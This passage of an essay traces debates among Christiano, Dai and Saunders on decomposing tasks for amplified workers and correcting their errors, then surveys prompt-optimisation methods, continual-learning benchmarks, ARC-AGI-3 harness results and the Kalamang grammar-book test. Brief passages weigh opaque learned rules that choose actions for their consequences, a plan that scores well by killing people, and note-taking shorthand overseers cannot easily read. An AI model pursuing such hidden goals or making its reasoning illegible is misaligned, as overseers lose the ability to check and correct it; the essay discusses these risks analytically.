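- What are the most plausible meanings of the left part, and how plausible is each?
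- What are the most plausible meanings of the right part, and how plausible is each?
- For every pair of these meanings, what could the two parts mean together, and how plausible is that?

The worker then ranks the combined meanings. Most divisions produce nonsense. For example, a cut after "undisciplined" leaves an adjective with no noun, so anything built from it should rank low. A cut after "class" separates the subject from the predicate. The left part's meaning then contains a pointer to the children, and the right part's meaning contains a pointer to a property. The worker who combines them can write that whatever the first pointer refers to has the property the second refers to, without opening either pointer.

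Dai had picked the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. On the plain reading, some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, and perhaps others could. Christiano took the other reading to be that the undisciplined children in general tended not to sit still. He wasn't sure his procedure would find this second reading without either a very large search of the database or a search through nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with the plain one. He hadn't done the full analysis, because "doing the whole tree is exponentially slow".

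Nobody in the discussion counted the questions, but it is easy to do. For the three words "couldn't sit still", one question covers the whole phrase. Cutting after "couldn't" leads to one question about that word and three about "sit still" (the pair, then each word). Cutting after "sit" leads to three about "couldn't sit" and one about "still". That makes nine. If Q(n) is the number of questions about phrases that n words require, then

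Q(n) = 1 + 2(Q(1) + Q(2) + … + Q(n − 1)) = 3ⁿ⁻¹.

Each extra word triples the work, so Dai's 20-word sentence takes 3¹⁹ questions, or about 1.16 billion, plus another 581 million about how to combine the parts.

Most of these are repeats, and a system that saves its answers can skip them. The sentence contains 20 stretches of one word, 19 of two words, and so on up to one stretch of 20, for a total of 210. The system needs to answer for each stretch only once, which reduces the number of questions about combining parts to 1,330.

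The saving assumes that the meaning of a phrase doesn't depend on its surroundings. But "still" means "motionless" in "sit still" and "even now" in "he is still here". Christiano's procedure partly allows for this, because each answer lists possible meanings and the combining step can choose between them. The right meaning has to be on the list, though, and a worker who sees only "a time" may not think of the sense it has in "at a time". If workers also needed to see the phrase that theirs had just been cut from, there would be 2,661 different questions, which is still manageable. If they needed the whole series of cuts, no two questions would be the same, and the count would return to 1.16 billion.

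Christiano's confidence in the general approach came from a sort of game in which somebody names a task that seems hard to divide and he suggests a way to divide it. He found it very hard to get stuck. But each suggestion adds new kinds of question for the workers to answer, and the game doesn't test how well they would answer them.

### A castle on the door

Suppose a customer sends back a translation and says it is wrong. Saunders first suggested guarding against errors by running the same question several times, with different approaches or different random choices. Dai pointed out that this doesn't help if every copy of the worker misunderstands the same word, or if the whole field of linguistics is wrong about some concept. Saunders agreed, and said that recovering from such an error partway through a computation might require reinventing linguistics, but that feedback on the finished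 translation could give the workers evidence to work from.

He also suggested giving the workers a body of background knowledge along with each task. After feedback arrives, the tree gets a new task, which is to revise the background knowledge in light of the original input, the output and the feedback. The background knowledge is then the stored state s, and the revision is the update rule U. (Engineers have since built systems in which a language model edits its own instructions after feedback.)

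Saunders later gave an example:

1. A tree controls something that moves around a room with a vase in it, and nothing in its notes mentions that vases break.
2. One worker looks up vases in the notes, finds nothing, and carries on.
3. The vase breaks, and the tree gets negative feedback.
4. Other workers work out that the decision would have been better if the notes had said that vases are breakable, and they add this.
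5. Next time, the worker who looks up vases finds the new note, and the tree takes more care.

Saunders said that he and Dai were trying to find out whether the fourth step could happen in a reasonable time, since each worker understands only a little of the original decision. The example is also easier than most. A broken vase makes it fairly obvious which fact was missing, while a rejected translation may show only that something went wrong. The new note could also make a difference only because one worker was already looking up vases.

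Saunders thought designers could build a translation tree so that errors were easy to trace, just as some programs are easier to debug than others. Someone would start from the mistranslated word, find the worker who produced it, see which of that worker's inputs was wrong, and follow that input further down the tree.

Tracing a mistake may not show what to change, as an example from the German dictionary illustrates. "Das Schloss an der Tür klemmt" means that the lock on the door is stuck. The dictionary's translation for "Schloss" is "castle", so the customer gets "The castle on the door is stuck" and marks "castle" as wrong. Tracing the word leads to the dictionary entry, then to the ten readings and ten additions behind it, all of them correct. The fault is in the method, which picks the most common translation and ignores the other words in the sentence.

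In Dai's own, harder example, a sentence has two possible meanings, A and B, and the other language has no phrase that covers both. One large group of workers estimates how likely A is in context, and another does the same for B. The tree chooses A, but the customer wanted B. Thousands of small judgements went into the two estimates, and any of them might have been slightly off. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software could use her own sense of the language to judge whether the result of each step was reasonable. In meta-execution, a worker may see only that the plausibility of #7 given #12 is 0.3, with no way to tell whether that number is sensible. Dai couldn't see how this kind of error correction could work.

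### Passing the correction down

Saunders next proposed that the workers start at the top, where the customer has supplied the right answer, and work down without anybody having to recognise a sensible value. For each sub-answer, they would ask how it could change to make the final answer more correct. Those changes would become the feedback for the next level down, where other workers would ask the same question about their own sub-answers.

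This closely resembles backpropagation, the method that computes the gradient for every weight in a neural network. The model whose single weight was 3 can be split into two stages with weights of 1.5 and 2. An input of 2 becomes 3 after the first stage and 6 after the second, while the right answer is 10. The squared error changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 as the final output changes. The second stage doubles its input, so the error changes at a rate of −8 × 2 = −16 as the middle value changes. Backpropagation passes the −16 down to the first stage and multiplies it by that stage's input, 2, which gives −32 as the gradient for the weight of 1.5. The calculation requires only that a higher middle value would have reduced the error, and at what rate, not what the middle value should have been.

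Saunders thought workers might even improve on this, because a slope only describes the effect of small changes to a step, and a person who understands the step can suggest larger ones. For example, a worker who learns that "lock" was right could propose a rule for sentences that mention doors, rather than slightly adjusting a count.

Dai saw several difficulties. One was that the fault may lie in what a worker did, rather than in anything the worker received. Saunders proposed designing the tree so that changing the stored knowledge could fix any problem. In the extreme case, workers would look up the method for every operation they perform. The "castle on the door" mistranslation could then be fixed, because "choose the most common translation" would be a line in the notes that somebody could replace. But workers who look up how to do everything are close to Yudkowsky's workers, who run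 a program they don't understand.

Dai also suspected that backpropagation, which sends a correction to every part of the network, would take an exponential amount of time in a tree. Saunders replied that the fair comparison was with the original computation. Each step needs only one further visit, once the correction to its output is ready, and each visit takes a roughly constant amount of work, so one backward pass takes about as much work as the forward pass. This seems right, but it helps only if the forward pass was practical. A tree that used 210 phrase questions would need a few hundred more, and a tree that used 1.16 billion would need another billion or so to learn from one sentence. Saunders added that, as with a neural network, it might take several passes before the correction worked.

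Saving answers reduces the work in the forward pass but makes it harder to send corrections back. In Dai's sentence, the saved answer for any single word feeds into 19 combining questions, so up to 19 corrections could come back to it. Backpropagation handles this by adding numbers. It is much less clear how to add a suggestion that "still" should mean "motionless" to a suggestion that it should mean "even now". Dai noted that distillation also causes trouble. Once a single model gives the answer that used to take thousands of workers, there are no intermediate steps to correct unless somebody reruns that part of the tree.

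Dai still saw a problem: knowing the right answer to a question doesn't always determine what the sub-answers should have been. If a worker chose A because it scored 0.6 and B scored 0.4, the correction could lower A's score, raise B's, or do both. Saunders said that backpropagation usually adjusts all the inputs and lets later passes repair any damage. That works well with numbers because they can be changed slightly. But there may be no slight change to a sentence in the notes that helps, and then the workers would have to try combinations of changes. A step with ten inputs, any of which might be wrong, would have 1,023 possible sets of inputs to change. Saunders hoped that workers who understood the step could rule out most of them.

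By this point, neither was sure they were on the right track. Dai wondered whether Christiano had something quite different in mind, such as amplifying the system until it worked out better ways of reasoning from first principles, reinvented linguistics, and used that to translate.

### Keeping every case

Christiano said he didn't expect to use this kind of mechanism to fix errors, though he wasn't sure exactly what it should look like. When something went wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience and trust whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store. Workers translating another sentence about a Schloss and a door could then find the stuck-lock case and take it into account. Nobody would have to decide which worker had been at fault. He wanted the tree, given unlimited computing power, to make fewer errors than a model trained by reinforcement learning, rather than to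 make errors and correct them as that model does.

Saunders didn't think this avoided the problem. Statisticians draw a similar distinction between methods that keep all the data and methods that reduce it to a few adjustable numbers. You can estimate the price of a house by finding the most similar houses that have sold, which requires keeping every sale on file, or you can use the sales to work out a price per square metre and then discard them. If the tree keeps every case, each worker who makes a decision may have to go through all of them. With a million stored cases, the 210 phrase questions in Dai's sentence would require 210 million comparisons.

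Christiano's other option was to keep a "small sketch" of past experience and have the tree decide how to update it. The sketch takes less computation to use, but the tree has to work out what each new case should change in it, which brings back the problem of credit assignment. Saunders favoured a similar approach, in which designers would decide in advance which notes could influence each decision, and workers would revise the notes after feedback. He thought the notes could be readable sentences, unlike the weights of a neural network.

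The size of the tree didn't trouble Christiano as long as models could learn the sub-tasks. He said its computing time "should generally be exorbitant". Saunders admitted he had been balking at going from an exorbitant computing time to the exponential of one. He decided that a more efficient procedure might still help produce worked examples to train on, or reduce the number of rounds of amplification.

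Even with unlimited time, the workers would need to know which old cases were relevant. A search for "Schloss" would return every case about a castle as well as the one about the stuck lock. A translator who has never thought about doors could read all these cases and still not see which difference mattered. Keeping the evidence makes it possible to notice the pattern later, but doesn't explain how a worker would notice it.

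### When no worker has the right concept

Dai asked what would happen if the workers lacked a concept they needed to explain the evidence. His example was implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. Somebody who says that some of the children passed an exam usually suggests that others failed, although the sentence would still be true if they had all passed. If nobody in the tree knew about implicature, thousands of rejected translations might share a cause that no worker could name. Linguists probably haven't discovered every concept of this kind, so hiring better ones wouldn't remove the problem.

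Dai thought the tree would have to invent such concepts itself, and that a tree able to do this could presumably do science in general. That would make Christiano's position very hard to test, because whenever somebody found a task that meta-execution couldn't handle, its defenders could reply that the tree would do the research and invent any tools it needed.

Christiano argued, without relying on that reply, that a model trained by reinforcement learning gets better without doing scientific research, so it must use some other mechanism, and the tree should use the same one. Dai answered that the mechanism is a search for weights that perform well. Dai and Saunders had been looking for a version of that search suited to a tree, but Christiano had called searching for trees that do well empirically "scary business", because it brings back all the normal problems of machine learning.

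Christiano then said that some trial and error was unavoidable. He thought people should be careful with it and keep it to a minimum, although why minimising it might help was subtle. He asked Dai to imagine a black box containing a random circuit of 20 gates, which are simple components that combine signals. You can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but you can't look inside. He argued that at some point you can only guess and check, and that no clever idea about AI safety will change that.

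Finding a way to wire the circuit that fits the test cases is harder than storing the cases. As a rough example, suppose the circuit has 20 inputs and one output, and each gate combines two earlier signals with AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both). There are more than 10⁶¹ ways to wire it, though many of them behave identically. About 2,900 random tests would be enough to rule out, with 99% confidence, every wiring that gives the wrong output more than 5% of the time. A store of experience could easily hold that many cases.

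*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) examines the related question of whether language models can identify several types of black box from examples of their inputs and outputs. It draws on earlier research into choosing the most informative inputs. Choosing inputs well would reduce the number of tests and might expose parts of the wiring one at a time. But if the circuit is random, some guessing will probably remain.

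A tree could guess at wirings and record each one it tried, along with every test that wiring failed. The record would show how the workers found the winning rule, but it might not show why the rule works. In that case, the rule would be an opaque heuristic, like the possible shortcut for predicting solubility. In translation, for example, workers might find that customers accept more sentences when a certain word comes early. The tree could use this rule only with the separate safety argument that Christiano wants in such cases.

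He thought the main danger was a rule that itself chose actions for their consequences, since it might be pursuing the wrong ones. He expected any such rule to have some internal structure that an overseer could look for. Finding it could still be difficult. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes neural networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that researchers have yet to explain. It suggests judging an explanation by how accurately it predicts the network's success rate, or by how surprising that success rate remains given the explanation. Any surprising result in the explanation's own calculations also counts against it. A good score would show that somebody understood why the rule works on the inputs under study, but the safety argument would also have to cover what the rule does on other inputs.

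Christiano thought that a system that can see that two things go together, but can't understand why, has no choice but to act on the pattern. A perfectly well-meaning human assistant would do the same, and would sometimes cause harm. He hoped that an AI able to devise a plan that scored well because it killed people would usually be able to notice that the plan killed people. He accepted that this would sometimes fail, because a plan could score well for reasons connected with the deaths even if nothing the system knew revealed the connection. He left such cases out of his research because he saw no way to design around them without making the AI less competitive, and little reason to think them more serious than an AI's other possible mistakes.

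## Does skill survive being written down?

In 2018, Christiano, Dai and Saunders were arguing about trees that nobody had built. Researchers have since tested a simpler arrangement, a line of workers who each practise for a while and write something down before the next takes over. Some workers are people, and others are fresh copies of a language model with frozen weights. In both cases, the stored state s is text, practice supplies the experience e, and whoever rewrites the text carries out the update U.

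If the later workers do better, the text must have helped, but it may not have taught them a skill. Someone who can already do long division will make fewer mistakes after reading "check your working". New instructions may also raise a language model's score by bringing out an ability it already had. It helps to check whether the finished text contains anything the worker couldn't have known before.

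### Two lives and a message

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, tried this with 80 people in ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten simple video games, in the style of early Atari games, with two lives in each. The instructions covered only the controls, so players had to discover what to do or read it in a message from the previous player. In one game, for example, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching any monsters, and in another the player pushes boxes into holes. The message stayed on the screen during the game. Afterwards the player could edit it, add to it or leave it alone, and the next person in the chain received the result. Each player's bonus depended on their successor's performance as well as their own.

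The first players, who had no message, won almost 20 levels each across the ten games. On average, each later player won about 1.5 more levels than the one before, which would bring the eighth player to about 30. Later players also pressed fewer keys to finish a level.

A separate group had played the games alone, with as many lives as they liked. Each chain had eight people with two lives each, connected only by a few sentences, while a solo player could remember every earlier life. In most games the average chain still got as far as the average solo player, and took roughly the same number of lives. Chains and solo players were slow to learn the same games (the correlation was 0.87).

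The comparison isn't exact. A solo player who died went back to the same level, while each new member of a chain had to start the game from the beginning. People with unlimited lives may also experiment more freely than people with two. But the first difference made the chains' task harder, so their result is more impressive.

The median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. In a message about a puzzle called Relational, a player explained which blocks to push together, mentioned that the purple ones don't move, and warned against pushing a block into a corner. Early players mostly described what the objects did and what to do about them, and later players added more general strategy. Players did better when they had received more sentences of these kinds, but message length by itself made no difference.

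Successful players also did more of the editing, so a player who did badly tended to leave a good message intact. This made the chains fairly robust. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, and the next player then finished the game.

Tessler and colleagues thought these swings probably reflected differences in people's skill at video games, especially in games that needed quick fingers. A message couldn't pass on that skill, any more than Patel's saxophone teacher could. Knowledge of how each game worked did survive, and six sentences were enough to convey it because every reader already knew what a key, a monster and a corner were.

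Relay programming is harder for its workers, who get a programming puzzle and the same ten-minute limit as in Ought's Relay app. The first player receives the puzzle by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive, and so on until somebody finishes. One puzzle asks for the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The person who chose it expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours. Five hours is thirty turns, so the game tests whether thirty strangers passing along an email can replace one person who remembers the earlier work.

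One participant found that how much they could do in a turn depended heavily on the notes. On a puzzle about prime numbers, the notes gave a clear next step: write a fast test for whether a number is prime. The participant could do this in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other puzzles, the notes were ten pages listing everything people had tried but not what to do next, and the participant sometimes spent the whole turn reading. These are only one person's recollections, and the players were solving puzzles with skills they already had. Still, the video games never came close to this limit, because there were only six sentences to read.

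### One edit, step by step

With language models, the usual method is a loop. A model attempts some tasks using the current notes, and a program or a person scores the results. A second model call, given the attempts and scores, writes a criticism and proposes a change to the notes. The system then tries the tasks again and keeps the change if the score improves.

Suppose the notes are the German dictionary again, which always gives "castle" for "Schloss" because that is the most common translation, and the model translates four sentences:

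- Das Schloss steht auf dem Hügel. (castle, right)
- Wir besuchten das Schloss. (castle, right)
- Das Schloss an der Tür klemmt. (castle, wrong)
- Der Schlüssel steckt im Schloss. (castle, wrong)

The model gets two out of four right. The critic reads all four attempts and notes that both mistakes are in sentences about a door and a key. It proposes a new rule: "If the sentence mentions a door or a key, use 'lock'. Otherwise use the most common translation." With this rule the model gets all four right, so the edit passes its first test.

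The rule might only work for these four sentences, so the system also tests it on ten others it has set aside. Suppose the old rule gets six of these right and the new one gets eight. The new rule fixes three sentences but gets one wrong that the old rule got right, "Die Tür zum Schloss stand offen" (the door to the castle stood open). Both rules fail on a sentence about a bicycle lock.

Systems differ in what they do next. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes *SkillOpt*, which keeps one document of advice and accepts an edit only if the edited document beats the best score so far. It limits how much a single edit may change, much as a small step size does in gradient descent, and keeps a list of rejected edits so the critic is less likely to propose them again. Here it would accept the new rule and drop the old one.

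*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps several versions of the notes. For each version, the system counts the test sentences on which no other version does better. The old rule has seven: the five that both rules got right, the open castle door, and the bicycle lock, on which both score zero. The new rule has nine. The system then picks the version to edit next at random, in proportion to these counts, so the old rule has a 7 in 16 chance. A version drops out of the draw only if another is at least as good on every sentence and better on some, so a rule that handles an unusual case isn't dropped just because its average is lower.

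The critic has to guess which part of the notes caused a mistake, a problem Dai and Saunders also faced. Their workers could see only fragments, but a critic in one of these systems can read the whole attempt, including any error messages, and the test afterwards removes many of its bad guesses. When a system has several sets of instructions for different jobs, Agrawal and colleagues' method edits them in turn.

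### A straight line and a search query

Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, treat the notes exactly as a statistician treats the adjustable numbers in a model. One language model, the learner, has a text θ that describes a pattern, and uses it to predict y from x. After a batch of ten predictions another model, the optimiser, compares the predictions ŷ with the right answers and rewrites the text:

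θᵢ = f_opt(x, ŷ, y, θᵢ₋₁)

The new text takes effect without being tested. In the experiments, the model Llama-3 70B usually filled both roles, and each task had 100 examples. Fitting a line took two passes through the data, or 20 rewrites. Each rewrite follows ten separate predictions, so the total was 220 model calls.

Rewriting a sentence can be a much larger step than gradient descent would take. In the one-weight example, gradient descent moved w only from 3 to 3.8, but an optimiser given an input of 2 and a right answer of 10 can write "multiply by 5". It can also change the kind of pattern, as the optimiser in Xiao and colleagues' experiments did when it replaced a straight line that couldn't fit the data with a more complicated curve. Large steps can overshoot, and a batch of ten noisy points might suggest the wrong line. For stability, the optimiser is also given a record of the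 previous step.

These notes do contain something new, since a model couldn't have learned the slope of a line through a particular set of 100 points in training. But the model had already learned what a line is and how to multiply, so the notes had to supply only a couple of numbers, which ordinary statistical software would find almost instantly. Xiao and colleagues contrast the notes with the results of other methods for improving prompts, which in their tests often ended with a general instruction instead of a description of the pattern in the data.

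Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six harder tasks, including competition mathematics, following detailed instructions, checking claims against documents, and protecting private information when passing work to another model. They used two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B, a fairly small open model. For comparison, they also trained the weights of Qwen3 8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using 24,000 trial runs. GEPA did 6% better than GRPO on average, and up to 20% better on one task, with as few as a thirty-fifth as many runs, or fewer than 700. Across both models, GEPA improved on the starting prompts by an average of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, then the leading method for improving prompts.

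An obvious reason so few runs are needed is that a critic gets much more information from each one. GRPO reduces a failed attempt to a single number, the reward, whereas the critic can read the reasoning, the search results and the error message. However, 24,000 runs isn't many for this kind of training, since recent work has used hundreds of thousands. The comparison therefore shows that notes can improve a system sooner, but training the weights might still overtake them with a larger budget.

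How much of the gain was new skill? One of the six tasks requires the model to answer questions that need two searches, where the first search returns only part of the answer. The original instructions for writing the second query were:

"Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

A person given only this sentence wouldn't know what to do either. The finished instructions, which run to about a page, explain that the first search has already used the original question, that repeating it is pointless, and that the new query should look for whatever is still missing. If the first search found the population of one small parish and the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. This advice came from examining failures, so the system did learn something about its job. But most of it is what a manager would tell a competent new employee on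 the first morning. The model could probably have written a sensible query from the start if it had been told what the query was for.

The result in mathematics is even less likely to reflect new skill. GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 12% on problems from a 2025 American competition. The page of instructions probably made the model more careful in using methods it already knew, since a single page is unlikely to have taught it the mathematics it needed.

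More recent systems also apply this loop to agents, which are models that use software tools to complete longer jobs. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GEPA worked on a small programming agent, and the best-performing version had changes to both the agent's source code and its advice. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better tools, which can help a worker who has learned nothing.

### Subtracting what the worker could already do

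*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark designed to separate learning from existing ability. Each system does the same sequence of tasks twice, once allowed to keep what it has learned and once with its memory wiped after each task. The difference between the two scores is the system's gain from experience.

Suppose system A scores 80 with its memory and 78 without it, while system B scores 60 and 35. A is the better system, but memory adds only 2 points to its score, compared with 25 to B's. An ordinary leaderboard would rank A first and would not show that B did nearly all the learning. Comparing runs with and without memory also avoids most of the problem with prompts, because both runs start from the same instructions.

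The tasks come from six fields, and later tasks in each sequence share some hidden structure with earlier ones. In one, a model answers questions about a large unfamiliar database. At first it needs many queries to find out what the tables contain and how they fit together. A system that learns should need fewer by the tenth question. Then the testers reorganise the database, so only some of what the system learned is still true.

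Several of the systems had elaborate methods for managing notes, and they cost more to run and did worse than leaving the history of earlier tasks in the model's context. The plain history had the highest score, and it was still ahead when Asawa accounted for cost and for the gain from experience. He thinks longer sequences might change this, since a history eventually becomes too long to keep. For now, the result counts against replacing experience with a written digest.

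He gives two examples of what went wrong. In a sales forecasting task, a model lowered its prediction after feedback that it was too high. It was then told that the new prediction was too low. A person would try something in between, but the model went back to the original figure because it had lost track of the first correction. In the other example, a system with a notepad still had useful definitions in its notes from an earlier medical study. It rejected them as part of "a different study schema that doesn't apply here", although they did apply.

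Most of what these systems have to learn is information about a particular database or set of customers, which is closer to what a new employee learns in the first month than to linear algebra. Asawa himself is more excited about methods that change a model's weights.

### Games without instructions

Many of these doubts are about whether the model already knew the task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, reduces that problem by using games that nobody has played before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can take a few actions, such as moving in four directions or clicking a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones are harder and often add a new rule.

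A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as whether it finishes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions for a level and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

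A model needs some software around it to play, called a harness. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, the harness determines how the board appears to the model, what the model can remember and which tools it can use. This turned out to matter enormously in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for models from every company, and leaves the model to decide what to keep in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different settings for how long Astra reasons before acting:

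| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points to 80. (ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs, so small differences between rows may be chance.)

OpenAI had explained the two features in July, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief comments. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. One board has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record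 could hold at most 42 boards, and a game can easily take several times that many moves.

OpenAI's settings keep the private reasoning. They also summarize the conversation so far instead of deleting parts of it, which OpenAI calls compaction. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Neither set of figures separates the effects of the two features. But if the no-reasoning setting means that Astra did no private reasoning, there was none to keep, and the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% in that setting must have come mainly from the way the harness preserved the conversation.

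So the gap is poor evidence for learning through notes, and if anything it is evidence against it. In both harnesses, Astra's weights were frozen and it had to work out unfamiliar rules. The Standard harness puts it in roughly the position of a worker who starts from a predecessor's notes, with a few recent boards still visible, while the Provider Adapter harness is more like letting the same worker continue. Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Astra had little practice at working without it. A model trained to write notes for a successor might lose less performance in the Standard harness.

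Even so, 62.7% is a high score for a player with such a limited memory, and Astra's notes were good. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one, "14+=(59,11)" recorded the position of a control for a mechanism in colour 14, and other lines gave the lengths of the moving parts and the order in which to change them. An overseer with the game on the screen could probably follow this, but it wouldn't mean much to anybody else.

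### Keeping everything or keeping a theory

Other researchers have varied what a model keeps while leaving the model itself the same, which gives a clearer answer. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave a programming agent a complete log of every board, action and result. The agent can't read all of it, since a log may run to 320,000 lines, so it searches the log or writes small programs to analyse it. Without the log, the agent relies on notes and other files of its own. To find out how much those files were worth, Fox and colleagues deleted them after every call to the model. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on the public games, with at most 500 actions in each:

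| What the agent has from earlier calls | Score |
|---|---|
| Full log and its own files | 41.2% |
| Full log only | 40.7% |
| Its own files only | 24.0% |
| Neither | 19.9% |

In every case the agent could also see some of its recent conversation. The files it wrote for itself added about four points without a log and almost nothing with one. The log added at least 17 points. A player who writes notes has to decide what matters before knowing how the game works, and may leave out a detail that seems unimportant on level 2 but explains level 6.

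A program can search a log quickly, which answers much of Saunders's worry about keeping every case, as long as somebody knows what to search for. An agent that could only read the log scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, went further and had the model write its theory of the game as a program. Given a board and an action, the program predicts the next board. The system then does the following:

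1. It runs the program on every move so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
2. The model revises the program until it matches the history.
3. The system searches inside the program for a series of moves that should reach the goal.
4. It makes those moves one at a time, and stops as soon as the real board differs from the prediction.

In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The error showed that the model had missed a rule about colours, and which move had triggered it.

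On the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with this system, but 58.8% when it had to keep its theory in prose instead of a program, with everything else the same. On one level, where pieces of changing size had to fit together, the model using prose kept going back over the rules for connecting them and needed 1,219 actions. The model using a program tried out arrangements in it and needed 279.

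The check against history is also important, because an edit that fixes the current problem can damage what the worker already knew. In a game about mirrors, a model without the check changed its program to explain the current level. Its predictions for that level improved, but the share of the whole history that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without the check, the average score on the ten games fell to 62.3%. Prose notes can deteriorate in the same way, but nobody can detect the damage by running a paragraph against a thousand old moves.

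These results favour Christiano's view in one respect, since what the model learned was explicit and survived in a file. They are less encouraging for plain-language notes, because the most useful record in both experiments was one that a machine could search or run. A supervisor would need to read code to follow what the system had learned.

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge, which makes a high score misleading. The Decoder reports that one hand-made harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. This is less of a concern with PRO-LONG, whose instructions are about 30 lines long and work for all the games. The models may have an advantage on the public games, because some models came out after the games did. That could raise all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model does better with a log than with notes,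 or with a program than with prose.

The closest example of a line of truly fresh workers comes from a software company. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a version of PRO-LONG in which every call creates a new agent, connected to the previous one only by the files. Claude Opus 5 finished every level of 25 games this way and wrote 734 small programs. Its official score is 30.16%, but that isn't comparable with the 99.95% because the official test uses games that aren't public and doesn't let the model write and run programs. Strands Agents ran its own test, apparently on the public games, which anyone can study in advance. The public games are supposed to be harder than the official ones, so that difference at least shouldn't inflate the score. If the figure is right, forgetting everything between calls doesn't prevent workers from learning a game of this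 kind, provided that the log is complete and each worker can write programs.

None of this shows that a skill can grow over a long period. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has six to ten levels, and the player starts the next game with an empty log. The model already knows geometry, programming and search from training, and the new rules build on one another only modestly. Byrnes's objection was about much longer chains of concepts, each building on earlier ones.

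Fox and colleagues also tested agents on a longer task, the old computer game NetHack. The player explores a dungeon full of monsters, and death ends the game for good. A single game can take over 10,000 actions. They had an agent play five games in a row and keep its log throughout. The log made only a modest difference in the first game. Across all five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For another model, Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. The agents played five games with or without the log, so extra chances to get lucky don't explain the difference.

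But NetHack is decades old, and the models probably knew its rules from training. All five games also started from the same random seed, the number that determines how the computer builds the dungeon. An agent with a log could therefore have improved by looking up where the stairs were and what had killed it last time. To find out whether it had become better at NetHack, somebody would have to give it the same log and a different dungeon.

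## Can a book teach a fresh worker a language or a field?

A log of one dungeon helps a player who goes back to it, but translators rarely meet the same sentence twice, so their notes have to help with new ones. A grammar book offers rules that apply to new sentences, and several research groups have given grammar books to language models to see what the models learn.

### Five hundred pages of Kalamang

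In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. The language they chose was Kalamang, which has about 200 speakers on an island off the coast of Indonesian Papua. Its first grammar appeared in 2022, so models of the time were very unlikely to have learned the language in training.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) describes the materials and points out some weaknesses in the test. The grammar is 500 pages long and has over 1,000 example sentences with English translations and glosses, which give the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. One gloss shows that "bal" means dog, that "sor" means fish, and that the ending "-at" marks the fish as the thing eaten. The benchmark adds a word list and a few hundred more pairs of sentences. The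 book's author wrote it for linguists and didn't intend it as a course for learners.

The test had only 50 short sentences to translate in each direction. Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the correct answer. This measure is lenient. "The fish ate the dog" scores well against "The dog ate the fish" because most of the runs are the same. Aycock and colleagues used a stricter version, chrF++, which also compares words and pairs of neighbouring words.

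The human baseline came from someone who wasn't fluent in Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues object that this person could learn from the test sentences during the test. When Google's Gemini team later used the benchmark, the same person rated both the models' translations and the ones they had written themselves. Comparisons between the models and the human are therefore shaky.

A 500-page book was too long for most models to read at once, but Gemini 1.5 Flash could read it because its context holds a million tokens. Without any help, it scored 11.0 on chrF++ translating into Kalamang and 12.7 translating into English. With the whole book in its context, it scored 34.4 in both directions. For a rough comparison, the same model scored 65.2 translating Nepali into English without a book, because it had probably been trained on some Nepali.

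### Examples or explanations

To find out which part of the book was responsible, Aycock and colleagues separated the example sentences from the explanations. Gemini's scores were:

| What Gemini had in its context | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
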